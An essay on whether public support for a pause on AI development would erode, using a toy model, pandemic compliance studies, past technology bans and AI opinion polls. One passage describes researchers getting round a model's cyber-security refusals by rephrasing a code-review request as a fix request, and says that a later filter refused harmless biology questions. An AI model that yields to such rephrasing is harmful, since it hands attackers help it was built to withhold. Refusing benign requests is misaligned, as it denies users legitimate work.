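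Recent results have made it easier to imagine what future models could do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Anyone who followed this could reasonably wonder what the next model would do against cancer. If people judge dangers partly by how easily they can picture them, they probably judge benefits that way too.

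Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, a new drug has to go through years of trials. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. If testing is what holds medicine back, a two-year pause might delay new treatments by much less than two years. Opponents of the pause have no reason to mention this, and frightened patients are unlikely to work it out themselves.

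A pause would be hardest to defend when it withheld the benefits of a model that a company had finished but not released. On 2 December Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. If a pause kept such a model inside the company, outsiders would be in much the same position as the AIDS patients, because they would know that it existed, roughly what it could do and who was holding it back.

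A rival country could also make the loss visible. If China kept developing AI while the United States paused, Americans could read about better diagnoses in Shanghai hospitals and ask why they couldn't have them. Patient groups already exist for most serious diseases, so patients would not have to organise from nothing. They would only need to learn what they were missing, and AI companies lobbying against the pause would gladly tell them.

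### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 people lost access to AI models they already had because of a US government order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed online.

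The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to review some code for security problems but did so when they asked it to fix the code, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. According to Dawn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

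Complaints came at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that a product used by hundreds of millions of people was being recalled over what it considered a narrow flaw. Within three days about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 soon had, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order deprived defenders of their best tools for finding flaws before attackers did. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

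The defenders could point to specific benefits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 security flaws and then fixed them, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. But the loss over those weeks was probably modest. The open letter, quoted by SC Media, described the models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named several others with similar abilities. The signatories used this to argue that the order prevented little harm, but it also means that defenders had substitutes and still protested within days.

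The Next Web also cites a report that some of the executives who signed had warned in April about the dangers of Mythos. People can evidently fear a model and still oppose losing it. The day after the shutdown, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, launched a new model and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American AI. Its shares rose 33 per cent.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations. Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after an evaluation of the risk of the models reaching the wrong users ("diversion risks") (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and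 fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that some users soon complained the model had got worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

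Lutnick's stated reasons all concern security, not the benefits people were missing, but the complaints may still have hurried him. Anthropic said the original order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had no published conditions for lifting it and can't tell whether the government was satisfied or gave in.

The episode is weak evidence about an AI pause. It was a security order about two released models, and it did not forbid anyone to train new ones. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people who fear extinction from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. But any slowdown would have been a side effect. The order also lasted only 19 days, too short for fear to fade, and applied to only one company, which was already in a bitter dispute with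 the administration. Some critics saw the order as a punishment and might have accepted a general rule.

Above all, the withdrawal of Fable 5 made the loss very visible. People had used the model for three days, they knew it still existed, and an organised profession wanted it back. A pause on development would start with none of these conditions. But the episode suggests that a pause that also removed existing models would face serious opposition within a week.

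### Cheap and costly precautions in the pandemic

Covid restrictions took things from people every day, so the losses were obvious. To find out whether people tired of the restrictions, researchers combined surveys from 14 countries, with 238,797 responses between April and November 2020, and phone location data from 124 countries. They compared people's later behaviour with that in the first month of restrictions. They also adjusted for how strict the official rules were at each point, so that they would not mistake the effect of looser rules, such as reopened restaurants, for people becoming less careful.

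People cut back on a burdensome precaution while taking up an easier one. On a five-point scale, avoidance of gatherings was 0.68 points below its starting level after five to six months and 0.54 points below it after seven to eight months. Mask wearing was 0.73 points above its starting level at the first of these times and 0.99 points above it at the second. Physical distancing as a whole fell by about 15 per cent at its lowest point, which is a real decline, but most people were still keeping their distance most of the time.

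Fading fear explains only part of the decline in distancing. When the researchers also adjusted for the weather, the trend in deaths and internet searches about Covid, distancing still fell by 12 per cent. But they had no direct measure of how worried people were. Money doesn't explain the decline well either, because distancing fell at least as much in rich countries as in poor ones. Distancing may get harder the longer it goes on, while wearing a mask becomes a habit. Masks also became easier to buy during 2020, and official advice to wear them became clearer.

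An AI pause requires even less daily effort from most people than wearing a mask. They don't have to do anything, so they can't tire of doing it. For a company that can't sell its next model, or a patient who believes the pause is holding back a treatment, the burden would build up more like that of staying at home. The pandemic results therefore suggest fairly steady acceptance among the general public and growing impatience among the people who feel the restriction directly.

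Distancing also declined less in countries where people generally trust strangers, perhaps because they expected others to keep their distance. Trust in institutions made little difference. Companies that agreed to a pause would similarly need to trust each other to keep to it.

Support for a rule can fall before people stop obeying it, though. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, while their behaviour stayed mostly stable. During an AI pause, people would have no equivalent of the daily counts of hospital patients that let them follow the danger in the pandemic.

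The length of a restriction seems to matter a great deal to public support. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a lockdown's length reduced people's willingness to accept it much more than its extent did. If people feel the same way about AI, they might prefer a strict one-year pause to a mild five-year one. In American surveys, support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 but had stabilised by November, so support can decline without disappearing.

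Weariness alone can also reduce effort. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found, in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, that those who were more tired of the precautions said they followed them less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel more demotivated also reduced their intention to comply. During an AI pause, this would matter mostly for inspectors and company staff, who have to keep doing tedious work to make the pause effective.

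### When the felt benefit overtakes the felt danger

A simple model can show how long support for a pause lasts if fear fades while people become more aware of what they are missing. Let *D* be the perceived harm the pause prevents, and *B* the perceived benefit it withholds. Support lasts as long as *D* is larger than *B*.

Suppose *D* starts four times as large as *B*, then falls by 15 per cent a year while *B* grows by 10 per cent a year. (The rates compound continuously. All of the numbers are invented.) After *t* years:

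*D* = 4 × e^(−0.15*t*)

*B* = e^(0.10*t*)

The two are equal when 4 = e^(0.25*t*), which gives:

*T* = ln 4 / (0.15 + 0.10) = 1.386 / 0.25 ≈ 5.5 years

The rates add up, so either one can end support without the other, but together they do it much sooner.

| Assumption changed | Years until support ends |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Felt benefit doesn't grow | 9.2 |
| Fear doesn't fade | 13.9 |
| Fear fades by 30 per cent a year | 3.5 |
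| Felt danger starts eight times as large | 8.3 |
| Felt danger starts only twice as large | 2.8 |

If the benefits of unbuilt models stay invisible, as Bastiat's argument suggests, the second row of the table applies, and support lasts about nine years instead of five and a half. Fading fear alone is still enough to end support, unless the fear stops fading at some level above *B*.

Doubling the initial fear adds only about 2.8 years. A new incident that doubled *D* during the pause would add the same amount, as long as it came before support ended and the new fear faded at the old rate. Doubling *B* would subtract 2.8 years. Because of loss aversion, switching off models people already use could roughly double *B*, which might halve the pause's expected length from the start.

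The rates matter more than the starting point, and nobody knows them for AI. Flood insurance gives a rough idea of how fast fear could fade. If fear faded by 15 per cent a year, about a quarter of it would be left after nine years. Gallagher could no longer detect any extra insurance purchases by then, so fear may fade faster than that for many people. But just outside New York's flood zone, the extra purchases did not fade at all in nine years, so for others it may fade much more slowly.

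Supporters would also start with different ratios of *D* to *B*. Suppose a quarter of a pause's supporters begin with *D* less than twice *B*, and another quarter with *D* more than eight times *B*. At the original rates, the first quarter would leave within 2.8 years, and the second would stay for more than 8.3 years. A pause that started with 60 per cent support would lose its majority when a sixth of its supporters left. That would happen before the end of the third year, well before the typical supporter changed their mind.

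## What happened to earlier pauses and bans on technologies

Governments and scientists have restricted other technologies for anything from seven months to more than fifty years. A few restrictions ended much as the model of fading fear and growing benefits predicts. Others lasted long after most people had stopped worrying. The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals is still in force, although its members have largely prevented the harm they feared.

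### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left the area. Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied roughly 30 per cent of its electricity, according to The Standard's *As Fukushima memories fade Japan embraces a nuclear powered future*. Operators shut them all down, some immediately and others when they were next due for maintenance, and by May 2012 none was running. Two reactors restarted that summer and ran for a little over a year. After that, Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

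After Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, power companies burned imported gas, coal and oil instead. Spending on imported liquefied natural gas rose from about 20 billion dollars in 2010 to 70 billion in 2013, according to *Nuclear Power in Japan*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. Electricity prices rose by an average of 37 per cent over four years, with large differences between regions. By 2024, households were paying about 53 per cent more per unit than in 2010 and industry about 83 per cent more, according to the energy ministry's *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation* (2026). The shutdown doesn't explain all of the increase, because fuel prices also rose around the world and customers now pay a surcharge for renewable energy.

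The higher electricity prices also led to deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less electricity as it became more expensive, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result, perhaps as many as 4,500. Radiation from Fukushima will cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, according to models. These figures don't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because nobody can count the deaths from any further accidents it prevented. But it would take many accidents like Fukushima to cause 4,500 deaths from radiation.

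No family could have traced a death from cold to a closed reactor, but everyone could see their electricity bill.

Three months after the accident, 74 per cent of Japanese voters wanted to phase out nuclear power eventually. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has polled the public on restarting the reactors every year since 2013. Until 2021, about 30 per cent were in favour each time and 50 to 60 per cent against, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. Support rose to 38 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in February 2023. It has hardly moved since, at 50 per cent in 2024 and 51 per cent in February 2026.

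Support for the restarts jumped when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. If fear had simply faded, support should have risen gradually. In the 2023 poll, 81 per cent of people said energy costs had become a heavier burden. A poll by another newspaper, the Nikkei, found that support for restarting reactors if their safety could be ensured rose from 44 to 53 per cent between September 2021 and March 2022, amid surging power prices and warnings of shortages in Tokyo (BNN Bloomberg's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima*). Even some people who lived near nuclear plants reconsidered. A hotel owner in a town between Fukushima's two plants told The Japan Times (2023) that the rising bills were "really painful".

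But electricity prices had also risen sharply between 2011 and 2014, and opinion didn't move then. Perhaps fear had been weakening for years, but the polls did not show it until bills rose enough to make people choose. In that case, time would make support for a restriction easier to lose, and a sudden rise in costs would end it. The age pattern fits this explanation, since 66 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 supported the restarts in 2026, and the youngest of them had been small children in 2011. People also had more reason to relax by 2022, because Japan had tightened its safety rules and ten reactors had restarted without a serious accident.

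Those ten reactors restarted while most people still opposed restarting them. The government that had planned to phase out nuclear power lost an election in December 2012, and its successor dropped the plan in 2014. The World Nuclear Association thinks the phase-out plan helped bring that government down, but this is doubtful because most voters opposed the restarts. It seems more likely that voters chose the new government for other reasons and got its energy policy as well.

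Under rules Japan introduced in July 2013, each reactor must pass a new safety review and its operator needs the consent of local governments, so most of the restarts were not reversals. The upgrades typically cost between 700 million and 1 billion dollars per reactor. One company had to plan a sea wall 29 metres high instead of 14.8. The regulator rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault runs beneath it. In 2022 the prime minister announced a plan to have 16 reactors running by the following summer, but did not achieve it. As fear faded, the government could come to favour restarts much sooner than a reactor could pass the review.

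Other changes did loosen the restrictions. A 2023 law lets reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting the years they spent offline, and in 2025 the government dropped its commitment to depend on nuclear power as little as possible, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*.

By autumn 2026, 15 of Japan's 33 remaining reactors had restarted. They account for 14.6 of the 33.1 gigawatts of total capacity, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. Nuclear power supplied 9.4 per cent of the country's electricity in the 2024 financial year, less than a third of its old share. The fifteenth reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. It restarted in January after nearly 14 years offline and soon helped meet demand during a global oil crisis, as Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest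 nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*.

Japan's return to nuclear power could still stall. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September its president resigned and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. The scandal revived public distrust of nuclear power, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

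Japan's nuclear output has not fully recovered, although the world's has. Global output fell by more than 10 per cent between 2010 and 2012, regained its old level before the end of the decade, and reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025. But much of the growth since 2012 came from new reactors in China, India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Japan's reactors produced only 97.2 terawatt-hours in the 2025 financial year (NucNet's *15 out of a possible 33 units have now returned to service*).

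Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the same accident and never reversed the decision. Public opposition to nuclear power rose from 31 to 73 per cent within about a year, and the government set the end of 2022 as the deadline for closing every reactor. Russia then cut its gas supplies and electricity prices soared, but the government kept the last three reactors open for only another three and a half months. By the time they closed in April 2023, polls showed that most Germans thought closing them was wrong. The cost had changed people's minds, as it did in Japan, but the operators had spent years preparing to shut down and an anti-nuclear party was in the governing coalition.

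### The ban on offshore drilling

In 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and fouled miles of coast. For decades afterwards, Californians generally put environmental protection ahead of more oil, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. In 1981 Congress barred the government from spending money on oil and gas leasing in some coastal waters. It attached the ban to a spending bill and had to renew it every year. President George H. W. Bush added an executive ban in 1990. By 2008 the congressional ban covered 85 per cent of American coastal waters, according to JURIST's *Bush lifts executive order banning offshore oil drilling* (2008).

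For most of that time, drivers had little reason to think about the oil under those waters, because they could buy petrol made from other oil. That changed in the summer of 2008, when petrol passed 4 dollars a gallon. In California, support for more offshore drilling rose by 10 points in a year to 51 per cent, the first time supporters had outnumbered opponents since the Public Policy Institute of California began asking in 2003 (*Californians Back Offshore Drilling by Slim Margin*, 2008). Rosentiel (2008) reported a similar shift across the country in *Gas Prices Pump Up Support for Drilling*.

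President George W. Bush lifted his father's executive ban on 14 July. This had little effect while the congressional ban remained, but it let him blame Congress for the price of petrol. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2008) presented the Democratic majority as the only thing keeping Americans from vast oil resources. Bush also threatened to veto any spending bill that renewed the ban. In September the Democrats gave way, and the House passed a spending bill without the ban by 370 votes to 58, according to Scientific American's *House votes to let offshore drilling ban expire*. The margin exaggerates support for drilling because the bill also funded much of the government. The congressional ban expired on 30 September.

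*End of an Era*, by NRDC, an environmental group that had defended the ban, attributes the ban's end to high petrol prices and an expensive lobbying campaign by oil companies. The companies had wanted access for decades, but high prices gave them an argument that voters could check at any petrol station.

It was a bad argument. The government's own energy forecasters had estimated in 2007 that opening the closed waters would have no significant effect on oil prices before 2030, because exploring, drilling and building pipelines takes many years. People blamed high prices on a ban that had very little to do with them. Similarly, voters who lost their jobs in a recession might blame an AI pause, and its opponents would have every reason to encourage them.

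The annual renewal also made the ban easy to end, because it would lapse the first year its supporters failed to renew it. They still renewed it for more than a quarter of a century, so a restriction with a short expiry date can last when the benefits people forgo are hard to see.

The end of the ban did not open all coastal waters to drilling, as Hagerty (2010) explained in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*. Other restrictions still applied in some places, and the government had to plan and hold lease sales before companies could drill anywhere new.

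By July 2009 petrol was far cheaper than it had been a year earlier, but support for drilling in California was still 51 per cent. The earlier price rise seems to have changed minds, and the later fall did not change them back. Then in April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, in waters that the moratorium had never covered, and caused one of the worst oil spills in history. By July only 36 per cent of Californians favoured more drilling off their coast (Public Policy Institute of California, 2010). A year later, with petrol prices high again, support was back to 46 per cent (Public Policy Institute of California, *Support Drops for More Nuclear Plants, Rises for Offshore Drilling*, 2011). Two-thirds of the drop after the spill had reversed within a year, although the price of petrol may account for some of that.

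### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The joined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

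In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists apparently complied, though no law required them to.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, or both. Scientists continued to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical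 research, turned this approach into detailed rules for the research it funded.

This ended the pause as planned, since Berg's group had asked for it to last until scientists could assess the risks and find ways to control them. The later loosening of the rules is a better test of whether people stay cautious when nothing goes wrong. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt and no known accident had harmed anyone.

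The lack of accidents was fairly good evidence of safety, because laboratories were doing thousands of experiments. But the safeguards could also explain that record, and scientists did not rely on it alone. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ, because it had lost the ability to live in the human gut. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice rarely became infected.

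There were also other motives for relaxing the rules. In 1978 scientists got bacteria to make human insulin, and investors were starting to put money into biotechnology. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. When members of Congress proposed laws on the research in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. Diabetics could already buy insulin from pigs and cattle, so patients put little pressure on NIH. The restrictions affected scientists most, and they also had the most influence over the rules.

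It is hard to say how much the rules would have loosened without the new evidence. The scientists who judged the evidence wanted to get on with their experiments, and they might have found weaker results convincing too. But nearly fifty years of genetic engineering have since supported their conclusion.

### Viruses, crops and supersonic jets

Some biologists make viruses more infectious or deadly to learn how they might evolve. Critics of this gain-of-function research fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for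 reviewing risky projects before funding them.

The public could hardly have noticed what it was missing during the pause in funding for gain-of-function research, and there was no sign of a campaign to get the research back. The pause ended because officials had meant it to last only until they had a policy. Attention to the danger returned after 2020, when many people suspected that Covid had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials could write stricter rules. Covid revived the restriction even though its origin was still in dispute.

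European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops fit less well with the claim that fear fades when no harm appears. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. British officials had told people that beef was safe, but "mad cow" disease then infected some who ate it, and many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. The EU resumed approvals under strict rules on labelling and tracing, while the United States, Canada and Argentina were challenging the delays at the World Trade Organization. In 2015 the EU let member governments ban the growing of GM crops on their territory, and more than half did. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain and Portugal.

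GM crops caused no disaster in those years that might have renewed the fear, and the evidence of their safety grew. A 2010 European Commission review of 130 research projects found that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. But the lack of disasters and the evidence of safety did little to end the restrictions. Shoppers lost very little by avoiding GM food, since ordinary food was on the same shelves at similar prices. In the late 1990s, a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes sold well in British supermarkets because it was cheaper. The supermarkets withdrew it after the public turned against GM food, and probably few people missed it for long.

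The EU has moved to loosen its rules on gene editing, a newer technique that makes small changes to a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a law that would free many of these plants from most of those rules, if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Supporters promised crops that could withstand drought and disease, and warned that Europe was falling behind other countries. Crops with genes from other species would stay under the old rules. An AI pause could similarly be loosened for a new method of building models that its drafters had not foreseen, while the original ban remained in place.

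The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because aircraft flying faster than sound make a loud boom on the ground. The government had tested the public's tolerance in 1964 by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. The ban stayed in force for more than half a century. Travellers missed the chance to save a few hours on a long flight, but most had never flown faster than sound, and ordinary jets took them to the same places for much less money.

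Fear of sonic booms could not fade while the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, because lifting the ban would certainly have brought them back. New technology weakened the case for the ban instead. In January 2025 a small test aircraft built by the company Boom flew faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban and replace it with noise limits. He also argued that the old rules had made American companies lose their lead. If quiet aircraft work as promised, this would be a good example of a restriction ending because the reason for it had gone.

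### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported in 1985 that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to cut production of CFCs. They later tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, and every country has joined it.

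Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around 2040 in most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. A NASA simulation suggests that without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. This is probably the clearest case of the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's critic was not the only one who thought the danger was exaggerated. In 1995 some Republicans in Congress tried to repeal or delay the American ban on making CFCs. They failed, and countries have since strengthened the treaty.

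The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs has probably lasted mainly because there were substitutes. Chemical companies had developed replacements by the early 1990s, and those that sold them did not want the old chemicals to return. Consumers still had working refrigerators. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so a country had little to gain by refusing to join.

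The danger also remained measurable. Satellites still show a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica every year, which makes it harder to claim the problem was imaginary. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace in the atmosphere, although it would use a lot of electricity and chips.

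### What the long restrictions had in common

| Restriction | Trigger | Length | Cost visible to the public? | Substitute | What ended or kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactor shutdown | Fukushima accident, 2011 | Complete for about two years; 18 of 33 reactors still shut in 2026 | Yes, in electricity bills | Imported fuel, at a high price | Safety reviews, a pro-nuclear government and the 2022 energy crisis brought some reactors back |
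| Germany's nuclear phase-out | Fukushima accident, 2011 | Permanent so far | Yes, especially in 2022 | Coal, gas and renewables | Law, long preparation and coalition politics kept it |
| US offshore drilling ban | Santa Barbara spill, 1969 | 1981 to 2008 | Hardly, until 2008 | Oil from elsewhere | Petrol prices ended it |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientists' own warnings | Seven months; rules loosened from 1979 | No, but scientists felt it | Few for researchers | Safeguards ended the pause; tests helped to loosen the rules |
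| US gain-of-function funding pause | Laboratory safety failures, 2014 | Three years | No | Some safer research | A review system ended it; a new suspension followed in 2025 |
| EU restrictions on GM crops | Food scares and distrust, 1990s | No approvals for over five years; strict rules since | Hardly | Conventional crops | Distrust and low cost kept them; gene editing may get easier rules |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | Sonic booms | 52 years to the order to lift it | Hardly | Ordinary jets | Quieter aircraft and worry about competition |
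| Ozone treaty | Ozone research and the Antarctic hole | Since 1987 | Hardly | Replacement chemicals | Cheap substitutes and trade rules kept it |

The clearest difference between the long restrictions and the short ones seems to be whether people had an affordable substitute. European shoppers had other food, travellers had slower planes, and refrigerator owners had new chemicals. Visible losses are largely the same factor, because people don't notice what a restriction takes from them while the substitute is cheap and works well. The offshore drilling ban lasted until the price of oil from elsewhere rose sharply. Japan's nuclear shutdown took away something people were already using, as the US government's suspension of Fable 5 did in June 2026, but the electricity supply held and most people accepted the shutdown until imported fuel became painfully expensive.

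Fading fear is a much weaker explanation. Opposition to GM crops lasted for decades without an accident, and the ozone treaty survived after the fear had gone. Fading fear may still matter by making people less willing to accept a restriction's drawbacks when they suddenly grow, as the Japanese polls suggest. New evidence of safety helped loosen the DNA rules, but similar evidence did little for GM crops, and the drilling ban ended without any new evidence that drilling was safe.

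Germany doesn't fit the pattern, since its government accepted an expensive substitute. The two short pauses on biological research don't fit well either, because they were always meant to be short. Without them, the comparison loses most of its short restrictions, so the case for substitutes depends on a handful of examples.

Eight restrictions also can't show how often restrictions fail. These are included because they are well known or make a useful contrast, and several count against the claim. Suppose governments adopted 100 restrictions on technology in the last century, and 90 lasted with little attention while 10 collapsed publicly. Historians would probably write more about the 10. Someone who picked four of each would find a failure rate of 50 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. A sample could also understate the failure rate, since people may have forgotten many weak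 restrictions that governments soon dropped. A fair estimate would need a list of every restriction adopted in some period, drawn up before anyone checked how long each one lasted.

Existing models would be the obvious substitute during an AI pause, and at first they would be a good one. But AI improves faster than these technologies did. A supersonic jet would have saved a traveller about as many hours in 1973 as in 2023, so the benefit people gave up each year stayed much the same. If researchers kept finding better methods and chip makers kept making faster chips during a pause, the gap between the AI people had and the AI companies could build would grow every year. The better AI would also become quicker to build, which would make it more tempting to end the pause.

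Rivalry between states further weakens the comparison. Many officials believe that a rival with advanced AI would dominate their country, whereas no government feared this from a neighbour with CFCs or nuclear power stations. Arms control may be a closer, though discouraging, precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, who might have discovered the programme.

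The nuclear shutdowns and the drilling ban followed events that people had seen on television, but nobody has lived through an AI disaster. Recombinant DNA and GM crops are closer to AI because people feared something that had never happened, but the restrictions on them fared very differently. The biologists who had raised the alarm about DNA later helped test the danger and announced that it was small. In Europe, much of the reassurance about GM crops came from companies that wanted to sell them and officials whom people had stopped trusting. If an AI pause produced good evidence of safety, people might find it much more convincing from scientists who had called for the pause than from companies waiting for it to end.

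## What opinion surveys on AI show so far

Polls show that Americans' worry about AI has not faded overall since 2023, even though there has been no catastrophe. In two series of polls, worry fell for a year or two but then rose enough to reverse most of the decline. By 2026, roughly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

Surveys so far test only part of the argument that support for a pause would fade. No pause was in force when they were taken, so nobody was giving anything up for safety. AI also kept improving, which gave people new things to worry about. Both conditions would change during a pause.

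### Questions asked in the same words

Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the shares depended on the wording, and many people chose a middle answer when one was offered. A trend is therefore trustworthy only if the pollster keeps asking the same question. Our World in Data (2026) counts two series from the pollster YouGov among the few sources that follow American views of AI over time.

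The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest figure, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

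Overall concern has held steady, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026, as you would expect if people were getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42 to 55 per cent. Younger adults use chatbots more than older people do, so familiarity evidently doesn't always reassure people. Much of their worry may be about work, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years.

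Gallup, another polling company, found a clearer but temporary decline. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. It rose again to 39 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Fear that AI will end the human race, the fear most relevant to a pause, followed a similar path. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about this possibility, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A second poll that month asked the same question after a different set of questions and got the same result. The figure was 43 per cent in November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36 per cent by early December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was 37 per cent in March 2025, but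 YouGov (2025) found that it had risen to 43 per cent by June.

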